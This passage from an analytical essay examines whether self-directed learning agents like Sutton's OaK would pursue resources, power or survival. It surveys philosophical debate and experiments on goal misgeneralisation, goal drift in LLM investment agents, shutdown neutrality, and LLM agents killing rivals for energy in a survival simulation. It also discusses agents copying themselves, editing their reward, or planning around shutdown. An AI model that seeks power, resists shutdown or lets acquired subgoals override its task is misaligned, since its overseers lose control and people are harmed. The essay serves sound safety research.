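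In STOMP, the planner ignores the bonus that the robot practised with, so on a quiet day it has no reason to choose the option for earning money. Even on shopping day, the option stops once the robot has earned enough.

(The robot's main policy could still have a drive for money in Omohundro's weaker sense, whether or not the robot ever practised earning it.)

Practice makes the distinction slightly less clear. The robot can learn much about an option from what it does for other reasons, but probably not everything, so it may eventually have to try the option out. If a reward for learning progress determines what it practises, the robot might earn money on a quiet day just because it is still getting better at earning money. The money would be a by-product, and the practice would stop when the robot stopped improving, but the by-products could matter if the robot practises on a real bank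 account or real locks.

### What would make acquisition open-ended

An option for charging the battery stops at 100% at the latest. Other features, such as the number of coins the robot has, have no upper limit. Suppose the robot earns one coin per step and its bonus for stopping is proportional to its coins. By waiting one more step, it raises the bonus from x coins' worth to x + 1, but the delay shrinks the result by the discount factor γ. (This ignores everything else in the stopping value.) The best option therefore stops when

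x ≥ γ(x + 1), which is the same as x ≥ γ/(1 − γ)

If γ is 0.99, the robot stops at 99 coins. If γ is 0.9999, it stops at 9,999.

Sutton and colleagues tested their subtasks only with discounting. For an agent that maximises average reward, the natural equivalent is to subtract, for each step the option takes, the average reward the agent would otherwise have earned. If each step yields a coin that adds 0.05 to the bonus, and 0.02 is subtracted per step, the robot gains 0.03 by continuing. This is true at every step, so the option never stops.

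An option that never ends would be nearly useless to the agent. The planner evaluates an option by where it ends and what that outcome is worth, so it would have no basis for choosing one without an outcome, and OaK should eventually delete it. An option that collects 9,999 coins and then stops is more of a concern, because the planner can use it.

Open-ended acquisition is therefore more likely to come from the main policy, which can choose one finite option after another. Suppose the robot puts away one toy every ten steps, and there are always more toys to put away. Moving a spare charging dock from the cupboard to the bedroom would save some trips and raise the robot's rate by 0.001 toys per step from then on, but the robot puts no toys away while it is moving the dock. The table shows the discounted net gain in toys for a robot that has to work out how to move the dock and for one that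 has practised moving things.

| Discount factor | Unpractised (50 steps) | Practised (5 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | −3.9 | −0.4 |
| 0.999 | −3.9 | +0.5 |
| 0.9999 | +5.0 | +9.5 |

The short-sighted robot leaves the dock in the cupboard, the far-sighted one moves it, and for a robot in between, the choice depends on practice. In theory, an agent that maximised average reward over an endless future should accept any finite delay for any lasting improvement, however slight, because a one-off loss doesn't change an average over infinite time. Real agents only approximate this, and they have no guarantee that an improvement will last.

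The reward also matters. A robot rewarded for toys has little use for a tenth dock because the number of toys is limited. Profit and income, which Silver and Sutton list as possible rewards, have no such limit.

Finally, an agent that builds features out of other features can keep finding new things to acquire, such as the tools in a workshop behind a door it has just learned to open. Each resulting option ends, but the agent can then start another, and it will keep going only as long as it expects the next step to bring more reward. The new features therefore give the agent more ways to earn reward without giving it a new reason to acquire things.

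### Useful to have, but not always worth getting

Philosophers have objected to several parts of the general thesis. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow disputes Bostrom's inference that an agent will probably pursue something because it would be useful. Being a billionaire would help most of us, but few of us try to become one, because trying would take too much time and would probably fail. An AI whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and gather resources, because that would delay the milk.

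Sharadin raises a related difficulty in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, which is that the argument needs an account of what it means for something to "promote" a goal.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates three claims. Goal Realization holds that some things would help with a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit holds that a wide range of agents would probably pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit holds that they would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. An agent may have reasons not to pursue something useful by every available means. Thorstad, for example, could use more money but wouldn't rob a bank, even if sure of getting away with it, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too.

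The distinction is sound, but practice can make a useful resource worth fetching, which narrows the gap between the first two claims. With a discount factor of 0.999, the spare dock was useful to both robots but worth fetching only for the one that had practised. Gallow anticipates the reply that a superintelligence could acquire things at little loss to itself, and answers that we can't know what counts as a loss to an agent without knowing what it wants. That answer is fair when the goals are unknown, but an OaK agent has a stated reward, and its losses are the reward it forgoes and the penalties it incurs. Learned skills reduce the forgone reward by saving time.

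The penalties play the same role as the scruples Thorstad describes. A large enough penalty for theft would apply during practice too, like the one for broken vases, but if the designers never thought to penalise theft, the robot has no equivalent of a scruple against it.

### What counting goals can predict

Thorstad also objects that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. Suppose a person values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make this person a robber. If we add blackmail and murder to the list, most rearrangements favour some crime, but this doesn't make the person any more likely to have become a criminal.

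Thorstad also describes Dreamland, which an agent can enter but never leave, and where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If designers replace the off state with a Dreamland with enough states, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. If that is right, designers have an easy fix. But if any sensible agent would treat counting sheep forever as much the same as being switched off, then the number of states is not a good guide to what the agent would do.

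Defenders can say that we shouldn't rely on training to produce harmless goals. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that an agent with bad goals would behave well as long as it expected its supervisors to penalise misconduct, and that the high rewards it got would reinforce those goals. This is a reason not to assume that trained agents resemble well-brought-up people, but it doesn't show that their goals are spread evenly over all the possibilities, so Thorstad's objection to the counting stands.

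The inference about STOMP relies on changes within one agent's life, such as money becoming useful and then useless again a few days later, so it doesn't need the counting. Someone who rejects all the theorems could still expect an OaK agent to practise earning money, if money often helps it get reward. But this conclusion is weaker, because it concerns what the agent will be able to do, not how far it will go to get money.

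What if we do grant that an agent's goals are random? Gallow finds that rationality alone would then favour three kinds of choice: those that leave less to chance, those that keep the agent's desires from changing, and those that offer more choices later. He finds no such tendency towards resources, self-improvement or survival. (Even the second is in dispute, since *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. In OaK the question arises only for the reward, because the agent is supposed to discard subgoals freely.)

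Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, answers Gallow and an earlier version of Thorstad's paper, and partly defends the thesis. Tarsney counts an agent as having more power if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over outcomes. An agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose a situation that offers everything the alternative does and more. If something widens the agent's range in every direction, as extra money might, an agent with almost any goals will choose it and even take some risk to get it.

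Tarsney acknowledges that few real choices are like that, because most actions close off some options. Often there is also no fact about which choice gives more power. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One choice lets the agent rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The other choice lets it raise the chance of one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the rest at 1/6.

Suppose an agent can either rule out one of four outcomes or raise the chance of another to 1/2. If it finds the first outcome terrible and the other three good, it should rule out the terrible one, which guarantees a good result instead of a 5/6 chance of one. If it finds only the second outcome good, it should raise that outcome's chance to 1/2, because the other choice gives it a chance of just 1/3. We can't say which choice is more powerful until we know what the agent wants.

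This limits what anyone can predict about an agent with unknown goals. It matters less if people know the agent's reward, because they can ask which resources would increase it. So looking at the particular reward and world is more useful than relying on the general claim that agents seek power.

### How much an agent would take

Thorstad's main objection is that the theorems suggest an agent will tend to keep its options open, which is far less extreme than disempowering humanity. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about nation-states, which seek power but don't always destroy their competitors, partly because they may care at least a little about people in other countries.

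Tarsney argues that an agent's reason to seek power depends on how much power it could get. If an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning that it could bring about almost any outcome with near certainty, then most goals give it a reason to try. If it is one of many agents that can all resist one another, seeking power is risky and uses up resources, and the thesis predicts rather little. One agent's power also doesn't always come at the expense of another's. If some friends are ordering a pizza and each would happily go along with whatever anyone else suggested, each has absolute power over the toppings. Once they want different things and won't give way, one person's power limits the others'.

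Thorstad also doubts that advanced systems would pursue their goals so crudely. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, imagined an AI that gives everyone tumours in order to find a cure for cancer sooner. When Thorstad put this plan to the language model GPT-4o, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This suggests that the model understood what was wrong with the plan, though its answer in a conversation is limited evidence of what a more capable system would do.

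An agent that learns only from its own experience, as Sutton wants, would not start with that understanding. It would not know what a tumour is or why anyone would object to one. It might eventually learn that people object to things, but whether it took their objections into account would depend on its reward. This part of Thorstad's case is therefore weaker for OaK than for language models.

### What inventing subgoals adds

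The old worry that agents will seek resources and control applies even without self-set subgoals. A capable planner with a fixed reward would look for money when it needed it, and would keep looking if it had a long planning horizon or a reward with no upper limit.

A planner without options works out how to get something when a job calls for it, whereas with STOMP the agent learns the option beforehand, for times when the feature is worth a lot. The robot may therefore already be good at getting keys by the time someone gives it a job in which a neighbour's key would help.

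The skills also carry over to other tasks. A robot that learned to get through locked doors while tidying can use the same option for shopping, repairs and any task the family gives it later. Watching it tidy for a month would not show how it might use the skill on another task, particularly if tidying rarely required it.

Designers can foresee less about an agent that sets its own subgoals, and this is the hardest difference to deal with. Someone who knows the agent's reward can at least reason about what would increase it. But the agent's skills also depend on which features it happened to construct and which subtasks it kept, and both depend on everything it has experienced. Two robots with the same reward could have quite different skills after a year in different flats.

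The ability to invent subgoals makes an agent better at acquiring things, and makes it harder to predict which things it will acquire. It doesn't by itself make the agent seek more of them than its reward justifies, but this is true only if the subgoal bonuses are left out of the total that the main policy maximises.

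## How a subgoal can stop serving the reward that produced it

An OaK agent leaves its subtask bonuses out of the total that its main policy maximises. But the bonus still shapes what the agent does while carrying out an option, and a large enough one can make it behave as if the original reward hardly mattered.

### When the bonus is too large

Sutton and colleagues tested this in their two-room grid, where each step in the penalty region subtracts 1 from the agent's reward. They had the agent learn the hallway option with four different bonus weights.

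Going around the penalty region takes more steps than crossing it. With a discount factor of 0.99, each extra step reduces the bonus by about 1%, and the agent has to weigh that loss against the penalties it avoids.

| Bonus weight | Cost of one step's delay | Longest detour worth taking to avoid one penalised step | What the learned option does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001 | No limit | Avoids the penalty region |
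| 1 | 0.01 | No limit | Avoids the penalty region |
| 10 | 0.1 | About 10 steps | Something in between |
| 100 | 1 | About 1 step | Takes the shortest path, through the penalties |

The first two rows have no limit because the whole bonus is worth no more than one penalty, so the agent can't gain overall by crossing.

With a bonus weight of 100, planning was as slow as with an option that ignored the reward altogether. A weight of 10 kept most of the speed advantage over that option. A weight of 0.1 gave the fastest planning at first, probably because the option was already close to the best policy for the whole task, but slower planning later. Too small a bonus can therefore also slow planning, because an option that only repeats the main task adds little.

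The researchers chose these weights by hand. STOMP would set the weight to one of the higher values that the feature's contribution has had. Nothing in this grid is worth more than 1, so STOMP could arrive at a weight of 100 only if its value estimate were badly wrong.

In a larger world, a large bonus weight could come from the robot's own experience. Suppose a full battery once allowed the tidying robot to put away 100 toys after a party. With a bonus weight of 100, the robot would learn to knock over a vase, at a penalty of 1, if that got it to the dock two steps sooner. Doing so is worth the penalty on the day of the party, but not on a day with three toys on the floor.

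Planning gives some protection, because the option's model predicts the broken vase, and the planner won't choose the option if a charge is worth less than the vase. But if a charge is worth more, the planner still rates the option above not charging, and the robot may break a vase it could have gone around. To find the way around, the robot would have to plan with its basic moves, which is the slow process that options were meant to replace.

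### When curiosity outweighs the task

The planner offers no such protection against an intrinsic reward, because that reward is added to the main total. Suppose the robot puts away one toy every ten steps, so the task earns it 0.1 per step. The random television earns it 0.25 per press for surprise, multiplied by the weight β. With β at 0.3, the television earns it 0.075 per step and the robot tidies, but with β at 0.5, the television earns it 0.125 per step and the robot stays there.

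The balance can also shift without anyone changing β, because the remaining toys take longer to find as the flat gets tidier. Once the robot with a β of 0.3 needs more than about 13 steps per toy, it gets more reward from the television than from the toys. A family that had watched the robot only in a messy flat would have no warning of this.

### When the value function is wrong

An agent with no bonuses and no curiosity can still pursue the wrong thing, because it judges its plans with a learned value function. AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes makes this point in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a reply to Silver and Sutton. Training brings the value function close to the reward in situations like those the agent has experienced, but an inventive plan can lead to quite different situations, where the function's estimate may be very wrong.

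The agent's experience there will correct the estimate for next time. Byrnes argues that this is too late for some plans, such as those in which the agent copies itself to another computer or edits its own reward function. Designers now deal with such errors by switching the agent off, changing something and trying again. Byrnes expects that to work until agents can plan around being switched off.

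Byrnes's main example is that many people avoid a highly addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. In his account, the brain's reward for taking the drug would be high, but their learned estimate of its value is low, and they act on the estimate. Some people even change the reward, for instance by taking disulfiram, which makes drinking alcohol unpleasant.

The drug example is ambiguous because addiction can damage people's health and make them lose their jobs, so someone who avoids the drug may be estimating their long-run reward correctly. A drug that was harmless and free for life would be a better test. Many people would probably still refuse it, and that would be a real departure from the reward.

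Experience tends to correct value estimates that are too high. Suppose the robot overvalues its dock by 6 after the family fits a battery that never runs down. If each visit removes a tenth of the remaining error, less than a tenth of the original error is left after 22 visits. If each visit removes only a thousandth, the same correction takes about 2,300 visits. The small step sizes that Sutton wants for most weights would therefore preserve outdated values along with useful knowledge. However, a persistent error might lead the agent to raise a step size, which would speed up the correction.

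An estimate that is too low can last indefinitely, because the agent avoids the option and so never learns its real value. The robot may have learned to force a stiff door without ever having waited for someone to open it. If it undervalues waiting, it will keep forcing the door, even if waiting would bring more reward.

An agent that proposes its own targets can also check them before acting. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes planners in which a separate estimator evaluates each proposed target and can reject bad ones. It focuses on correcting false beliefs about which targets the agent can reach. That should help with impossible targets, but less with targets that are easy to reach but no longer useful to the agent.

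### Coins, cheese and keys

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of an agent that stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. In the best-known example, an agent was trained on CoinRun levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

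They then examined the value function separately and found that its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, while a visible coin made no clear difference. When they made the end wall passable, the estimates were highest just before the wall, but the agent passed through it all 114 times it got there. The policy had learned to go right and the value function had learned to assign high value to the wall, so neither had learned to seek the coin. For an agent that sets its own subgoals, this means even an accurate value function wouldn't guarantee the right behaviour.

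Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) similarly reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to find them anywhere in the level.

The original failure was also easy to underestimate. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a standard agent that got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A program that only moved and jumped to the right at random got it in 55.50%, so the agent probably ran into most of its coins by chance.

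Armstrong and colleagues' proprietary method used 50 of the new levels, without any reward from them, to produce two guesses about what the original reward had been for. After a person picked the right guess and the agent trained on it, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels, compared with 65.42% when it pursued both guesses without human input. This is a real improvement, but the paper's subtitle, *Solving Goal Misgeneralisation*, overstates it, since the agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins.

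*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why ordinary training can fail to correct such mistakes, using the example of a mouse looking for cheese in a maze. If the cheese is in the top-left corner in 99 out of 100 training mazes, a mouse that always goes to that corner loses at most 1% of the possible reward. Training that stops within 1% of the best result may therefore never correct this habit.

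Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training for low regret, which is the difference between the best reward the agent could have got in a maze and the reward it did get. The training process searches for mazes where regret is highest. For a mouse that ignores the cheese, these are the mazes where the cheese is somewhere other than where the mouse goes, so the mouse practises the cases it gets wrong. They proved that an agent whose worst-case regret is close to the minimum can't make this kind of mistake in any mix of the available mazes. In their experiments, existing regret-based methods did better than standard training but still failed in some cases.

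The remedy requires someone who can generate the revealing mazes and give reliable rewards in them. An agent that learns from a single stream of experience in a real flat can learn only from the situations that happen to arise. If the toys are nearly always in the bedroom, the robot might learn to go to the bedroom rather than to look for toys.

Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues comes closest to showing a subgoal that continues after it stops serving the reward. An agent was rewarded only for opening chests, and each chest took one key to open. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half of them were useless and the delay lowered its discounted reward. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode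 trying to reach the pictures in the corner of the screen that showed the keys it already had.

Keys were probably an easy goal to learn because they appeared more often than rewards. The same could happen to a robot that has long been short of battery charge or money and suddenly has plenty.

But the agents in these tests had stopped learning. An OaK agent would keep learning, so each useless key it collected would lower its estimate of what keys are worth. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how an agent behaves just after its circumstances change than of how it would behave a year later. How much harm the agent does before it adjusts depends on what it is collecting and whether anyone can undo the effects.

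### Means that become ends

A subgoal would be more worrying if it survived even after the agent had plenty of time to learn that it was useless. The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in 1937 that human motives do this, and called it functional autonomy. In one of his examples, a man who first went to sea to earn a living still longs for the sea after he has become a wealthy banker. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, used the phrase "subgoal stomp" in 2001 for a machine whose subgoal overrides the goal it was meant to serve. (The phrase has nothing to do with Sutton's STOMP.)

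Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors call this process "intrinsification" in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). Their main example is money. People first want it for what it buys, but pleasant things follow it so often that the brain begins to respond to the money itself. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest that a reinforcement learning agent could form the same kind of association. If gaining power often went with success, the agent might come to want power in general, not just the kinds that helped with its task. They describe this part of their work as speculative.

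The brain's response to money is weaker evidence than it seems. A value function would produce the same response, as the tidying robot's did when the robot reached its dock. The test is again to break the link between money and what it buys. When a government withdraws a banknote, most people stop collecting it. The miser who dies with a fortune under the bed is a better example of valuing money for itself, but even a miser may be keeping the money in case of disaster.

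In an OaK agent, the value of money should fall once it stops leading to reward, just as the value of the dock does. Money could become a final goal only if something prevented that correction. The value might change too slowly, the policy might continue out of habit as the CoinRun agent's did at the wall, or the agent might avoid the experiences from which it would learn that money had become useless. All three are possible, but the fact that power and success often occur together does not by itself imply any of them.

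Researchers have looked for early signs of intrinsification in language models. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave models a simulated investment fund and told them to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it owned. The models were to maximise profit first, until the fund was large enough, and then return to minimising emissions.

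All the models drifted further from the original goal the longer they had pursued profit. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds of trading, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet still kept almost entirely to the original goal after 64. Models failed to sell the shares they had bought for profit more often than they bought more of them.

The models seem to have drifted because they were copying the pattern of their earlier responses. When the researchers replaced a model's earlier responses with random text, the model drifted more as the number of these responses grew. When they replaced the whole profit phase with one long, meaningless message, the model mostly drifted little. However, most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant. The models also weren't learning from rewards during the test, so the test can't show whether repeated success would make profit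 a final goal.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the work with newer models in *Inherited Goal Drift*. Those models stuck to their assigned goal through 30 rounds of messages urging them to abandon it. But when the researchers had them take over a fund that GPT-4o mini had already steered off course, several continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered in the fund tests.

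In another test, minimising emissions was the temporary goal and profit was the real one. After taking over from GPT-4o mini, most models recognised that they should now pursue profit and invested new money for that purpose, but didn't sell the old environmental shares. An agent may therefore keep what it acquired for a subgoal even after dropping the subgoal. These results also make Sutton's worry about agents absorbing hidden goals from their copies look more realistic, since agents picked up a mistaken goal from only a record of another agent's behaviour.

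### The case for friendlier subgoals

John Wentworth and David Lorell think that a subgoal, unlike a final goal, comes with an unstated condition not to ruin the rest of the plan. In *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing Than Terminal Goals* (2025), they imagine someone whose only final goal is to bake a chocolate cake. Once the cake is done, this person doesn't care if the oven melts. But if they first have to go out for cocoa powder, they care about the oven, the eggs and the milk while getting it, because the cake requires all three.

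Wentworth and Lorell's second example is a restaurant where several chefs all care only about its long-term success. Each chef has reason to leave counters clear, put the eggs where others will find them and work predictably. Clean plates and money are useful for nearly every dish, so each chef also has reason to keep them available to the others rather than hoard them. Wentworth and Lorell suggest building an AI whose goals are all of this kind, with no final goal. It would try not to get in the way of anything useful for most plans, including people's.

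Reward-respecting subtasks already contain a version of this restraint, which is why the robot's stopping value for opening the kitchen door fell from 1.3 to 1.0 if it nearly drained its battery. With a bonus weight of 100 instead of 1, those figures become 100.3 and 100.0. A single step's delay now lowers the stopping value by about 1, more than the 0.3 lost by nearly draining the battery, so the robot would accept that loss to open the door one step sooner. A large enough bonus therefore makes the robot pursue the subgoal at the expense of the original reward.

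Readers of the essay also objected that the chefs all want the same thing. One reader doubted that an agent devoted to generally useful resources would respect anyone with other goals, and predicted that it would turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots. The reply was that the agent would build such things only where this didn't interfere with other plans, and would make them easy for others to use. That is how a well-designed agent of this kind would behave, but nobody has yet worked out how to specify the constraints or train an agent to follow them.

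Another reader compared the constraints to prices inside a company, where each project has to pay for the floor space and working hours it uses. An OaK agent's value function similarly accounts for everything the agent's own plans might need, but it leaves out other people's needs unless they affect the agent's reward. If the robot takes the garage key, it considers that it may need the key again tomorrow, but not that the family needs it tonight. So although the agent's subgoals leave room for one another, the argument gives no reason to expect them to leave room for other people's goals.

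OaK's other safeguard is to delete subtasks that planning doesn't use. This should eventually remove a habit of collecting useless keys, but the planner evaluates options with the same value function that may be overrating the keys. As long as the keys are overrated, planning will keep choosing the key-collecting option, so OaK won't delete the subtask until experience has corrected the estimate.

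Even with an accurate value function, the agent keeps what is useful to it. The table shows what this would mean for four of the robot's subtasks if deletion works as intended.

| Subtask | Brings more reward? | Good for other people? | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting spare keys after they become useless | No | No | Deleted once the value function is correct |
| Opening the kitchen door | Yes | Yes | Kept |
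| Getting into the neighbours' flat for more toys | Yes | No | Kept |
| Waiting outside a room until someone says "come in" | No | Yes | Deleted |

Neither safeguard addresses the case in the last row. A robot might learn to wait at doors while people's reactions affect its reward, and lose the habit when those reactions no longer affect it. The family would see the robot become less polite, although nothing had gone wrong with its learning.

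## What experiments show about agents seeking resources and control

No experiment has tested a complete OaK agent, because none exists yet. The closest evidence comes from agents that learned everything from rewards, without any human writing. Researchers have run many more experiments on language models, but those models were trained on text that includes many stories about people fighting for survival and power, so they may imitate that behaviour even if it was never rewarded.

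### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) had simulated agents play hide-and-seek in an arena with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. At each step, the hiders got a reward of 1 if they were all out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers got the opposite reward, and neither team was rewarded for using the boxes or ramps. The hiders had the first 40% of each game to prepare while the seekers couldn't move. Agents could grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it.

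At first the agents just ran and chased. After about 25 million games, the hiders began building shelters out of boxes, which they locked in place. About 75 million games later, the seekers learned to climb in using the ramps. After only another 10 million games, the hiders learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there before building. After 380 million games in total, the seekers learned to climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter. The hiders responded by locking all the boxes they weren't using.

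The locked ramps are a clear case of agents controlling resources as a means to something else. The hiders had no use for the ramps themselves and could not have got the idea from human text. They learned to lock them through an ordinary reward and a huge amount of practice, without subtasks or curiosity rewards, which supports Omohundro's version of the worry more than Hinton's.

However, the game made this result likely. One team's gain was the other's loss, so keeping tools from the seekers was almost the same as hiding. The designers had also included an action that gave a team exclusive control of an object. A test of whether the hiders had come to value locked objects for their own sake would be to remove the seekers, let the hiders go on learning, and see whether they stopped locking objects.

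The hiders' skills didn't transfer well either. Baker and colleagues retrained some of the agents on five new tasks and compared them with beginners. The experienced agents did slightly better on three, including locking boxes in a certain order. But they were slightly slower to learn to build a shelter around a cylinder, even though they had built shelters in millions of games. The researchers suspect that each skill was entangled with everything else in the network. Options are meant to avoid this by storing each skill separately, so an OaK agent might more easily reuse a skill for seizing things.

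### Agents with only intrinsic rewards

Baker and colleagues also trained agents in the arena with only a curiosity reward for reaching rarely visited states. The agents moved the boxes a lot when a state included only the boxes' positions, but much less when it also included details such as rotation and speed. How much a curious agent handles objects therefore depends partly on which features its reward covers.

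The choice of reward matters even more. *Information is Power* (Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues, 2021) compared three intrinsic rewards in a world with one empty room and one room containing two moving particles. The agent could see only its immediate surroundings and could stop a particle by tagging it. An agent rewarded for seeing nothing surprising often hid in the empty room. An agent rewarded for information found the particles and watched them without interfering. The third agent was rewarded for keeping the whole world, including the parts out of view, in as few different states as possible. It sought out the particles and stopped them.

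Only the third agent took control, and it was rewarded for something close to that. The information-seeking agent's restraint is mildly reassuring about curiosity, but it could observe this world without using any resources. It might have been less restrained if it had first needed to build an instrument, such as a telescope.

In *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026) added a need for energy. Their agents live on a 5 × 5 grid with food sources in two opposite corners. Every step uses one unit of energy, and an agent that runs out can never move again. None of the agents gets a reward for eating.

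One of the agents follows the maximum occupancy principle, introduced in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022), which rewards an agent for keeping its behaviour varied. In the version tested here, the reward for an action is −ln(probability of choosing it). An agent that picks among five actions at random earns ln 5, or about 1.61, per step. A dead agent has only one action left and earns nothing. The maximum occupancy agent travelled between the two food sources and went to eat when it needed energy. An agent that maximised empowerment mostly stayed near one source, as did one based on active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which the agent tries to reduce uncertainty and avoid outcomes marked as undesirable.

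All three agents sought energy as a means to their objectives. This is unsurprising, because running out of energy was the worst outcome under each objective. The researchers also calculated the best behaviour by planning rather than having the agents learn it, and they capped the energy an agent could store, which ruled out large-scale hoarding. The agents' objectives also favour keeping options open, which *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) identifies as a source of power-seeking in its own right. The worry about OaK, however, is mostly about power sought for the sake of an outside reward.

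Carissa Cullen and colleagues measured self-preservation more directly in a 2026 experiment described in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). They trained agents in grid worlds where pressing a button makes the game last longer. Their measure of neutrality is

neutrality = −Σ P(length) × log₂ P(length)

where P(length) is the probability that the game lasts that long. With two possible lengths, an agent that always chooses the longer game scores 0 bits, and one that chooses each length half the time scores 1 bit. Using a reward designed for this purpose, the researchers got agents close to the maximum while they still did their tasks well. So people can train an agent in a small world not to care how long it runs. The result doesn't tell us how much an agent with an ordinary reward would care.

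In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, the assistants that often reduced a bystander's control had also learned from scratch. The choice of objective made a significant difference only once an assistant could move any box from anywhere, so the effects of a badly chosen objective may not show up in tests on weak agents. Yang and colleagues measured the bystander's control but did not measure how much control the assistant gained for itself.

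There seems to be no comparable evidence about agents that set their own subtasks. Five searches of the preprint server arXiv for work since 2025 on curious, empowerment-driven and option-learning agents, and on agents trained from scratch, found no study that measured whether option learners seek resources or control. The searches didn't cover news reports or the wider web. Research on such agents has other aims. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) examines how curiosity and a drive for competence affect exploration in grid worlds with fatal dangers. Bagaria and colleagues want agents to reuse a skill in very different situations. That would make a skill for getting keys more valuable, but it doesn't show how many keys an agent would take.

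### Does reinforcement learning make language models more power-seeking?

*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (Yufei He and colleagues, 2025) compares models trained by reinforcement learning with models trained on human preferences. Its test, InstrumentalEval, has 76 tasks on topics such as evading shutdown, making copies of oneself and hiding unwanted behaviour. A second language model judges whether each answer shows instrumental reasoning.

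Models usually differ in more than one part of their training, which makes comparisons between them harder to interpret. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, therefore gave the test to 16 saved versions of one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, from successive stages of its training. The model first learned to imitate example answers, then trained on preferences between answers, and finally did reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code.

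| Stage of training | Answers judged instrumental |
|---|---|
| After imitating examples | 25.0% |
| After preference training | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

Between the first and last rows, 13 answers stopped being instrumental and 3 became instrumental. In a larger model of the same family, the share of instrumental answers fell from 35.5% after imitation to 22.4% at the end. So reinforcement learning did not simply increase the tendency, and much of the early rise came before it began.

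The decline is better supported than the peak. A second judge agreed with the first on 88% of the final model's answers but on only 55% at step 200, where chance agreement would be 50%. The decline might still be partly an artefact, because the researchers cut off every response at 1,024 tokens. Reasoning models often write more than that before they reach an answer, so if later versions wrote longer responses, the limit would have removed more of their conclusions.

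Some of the questions also prompt the behaviour they are meant to detect. In one, the model is in charge of a climate conference that sceptics plan to attend, and is asked to include steps that "humans may not immediately notice". Alparslan and colleagues found that three features of the wording, including a harmful tone, explained about 15% of the variation in scores. The wording doesn't explain the decline, because every version got the same questions.

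The more serious limitation is that the model only answered questions. Alparslan and colleagues acknowledge that training on mathematics problems gives a model little reason to acquire resources, so we can learn little from their result about an agent that gets more reward when it has more money.

### Survival in a simulated world

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed language model agents in a simulation based on Sugarscape, a 1990s model of simple agents competing for food on a grid. An agent uses 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay put, and it dies if it runs out. Agents can share energy, reproduce, or kill other agents and take their energy. The instructions describe these rules without telling the agents to survive.

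In the harshest test, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83% of trials.

Masumori and Ikegami describe this as the first empirical evidence of "genuine survival instincts" in such agents. That is too strong. The percentages and the spread of the results imply six trials per model, so 83% means five out of six. When the researchers added one sentence saying that the agent was a player in a simulation game, GPT-4o attacked in just one trial out of six. They suggest that its earlier aggression was therefore real and not strategic play. But if one sentence can nearly remove an instinct, it seems at least as likely that the model was responding to the kind of story it seemed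 to be in. (A gap as large as five against one would also arise by chance about 8% of the time.)

The researchers told agents that they could "attack and kill other agents" to get energy, and a starving agent had few other options. Milder instructions produced similar results, but they still listed attacking as an option.

In another test, the researchers told agents to collect a treasure. When the route was safe, GPT-4o always complied. When the route crossed poison, it complied in 33% of trials, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still complied every time. The instructions warned that an agent stepping on the poison would "die soon", but did not make clear whether it would live long enough to reach the treasure. An agent that did not comply may have been protecting itself, or it may have concluded that the task was impossible.

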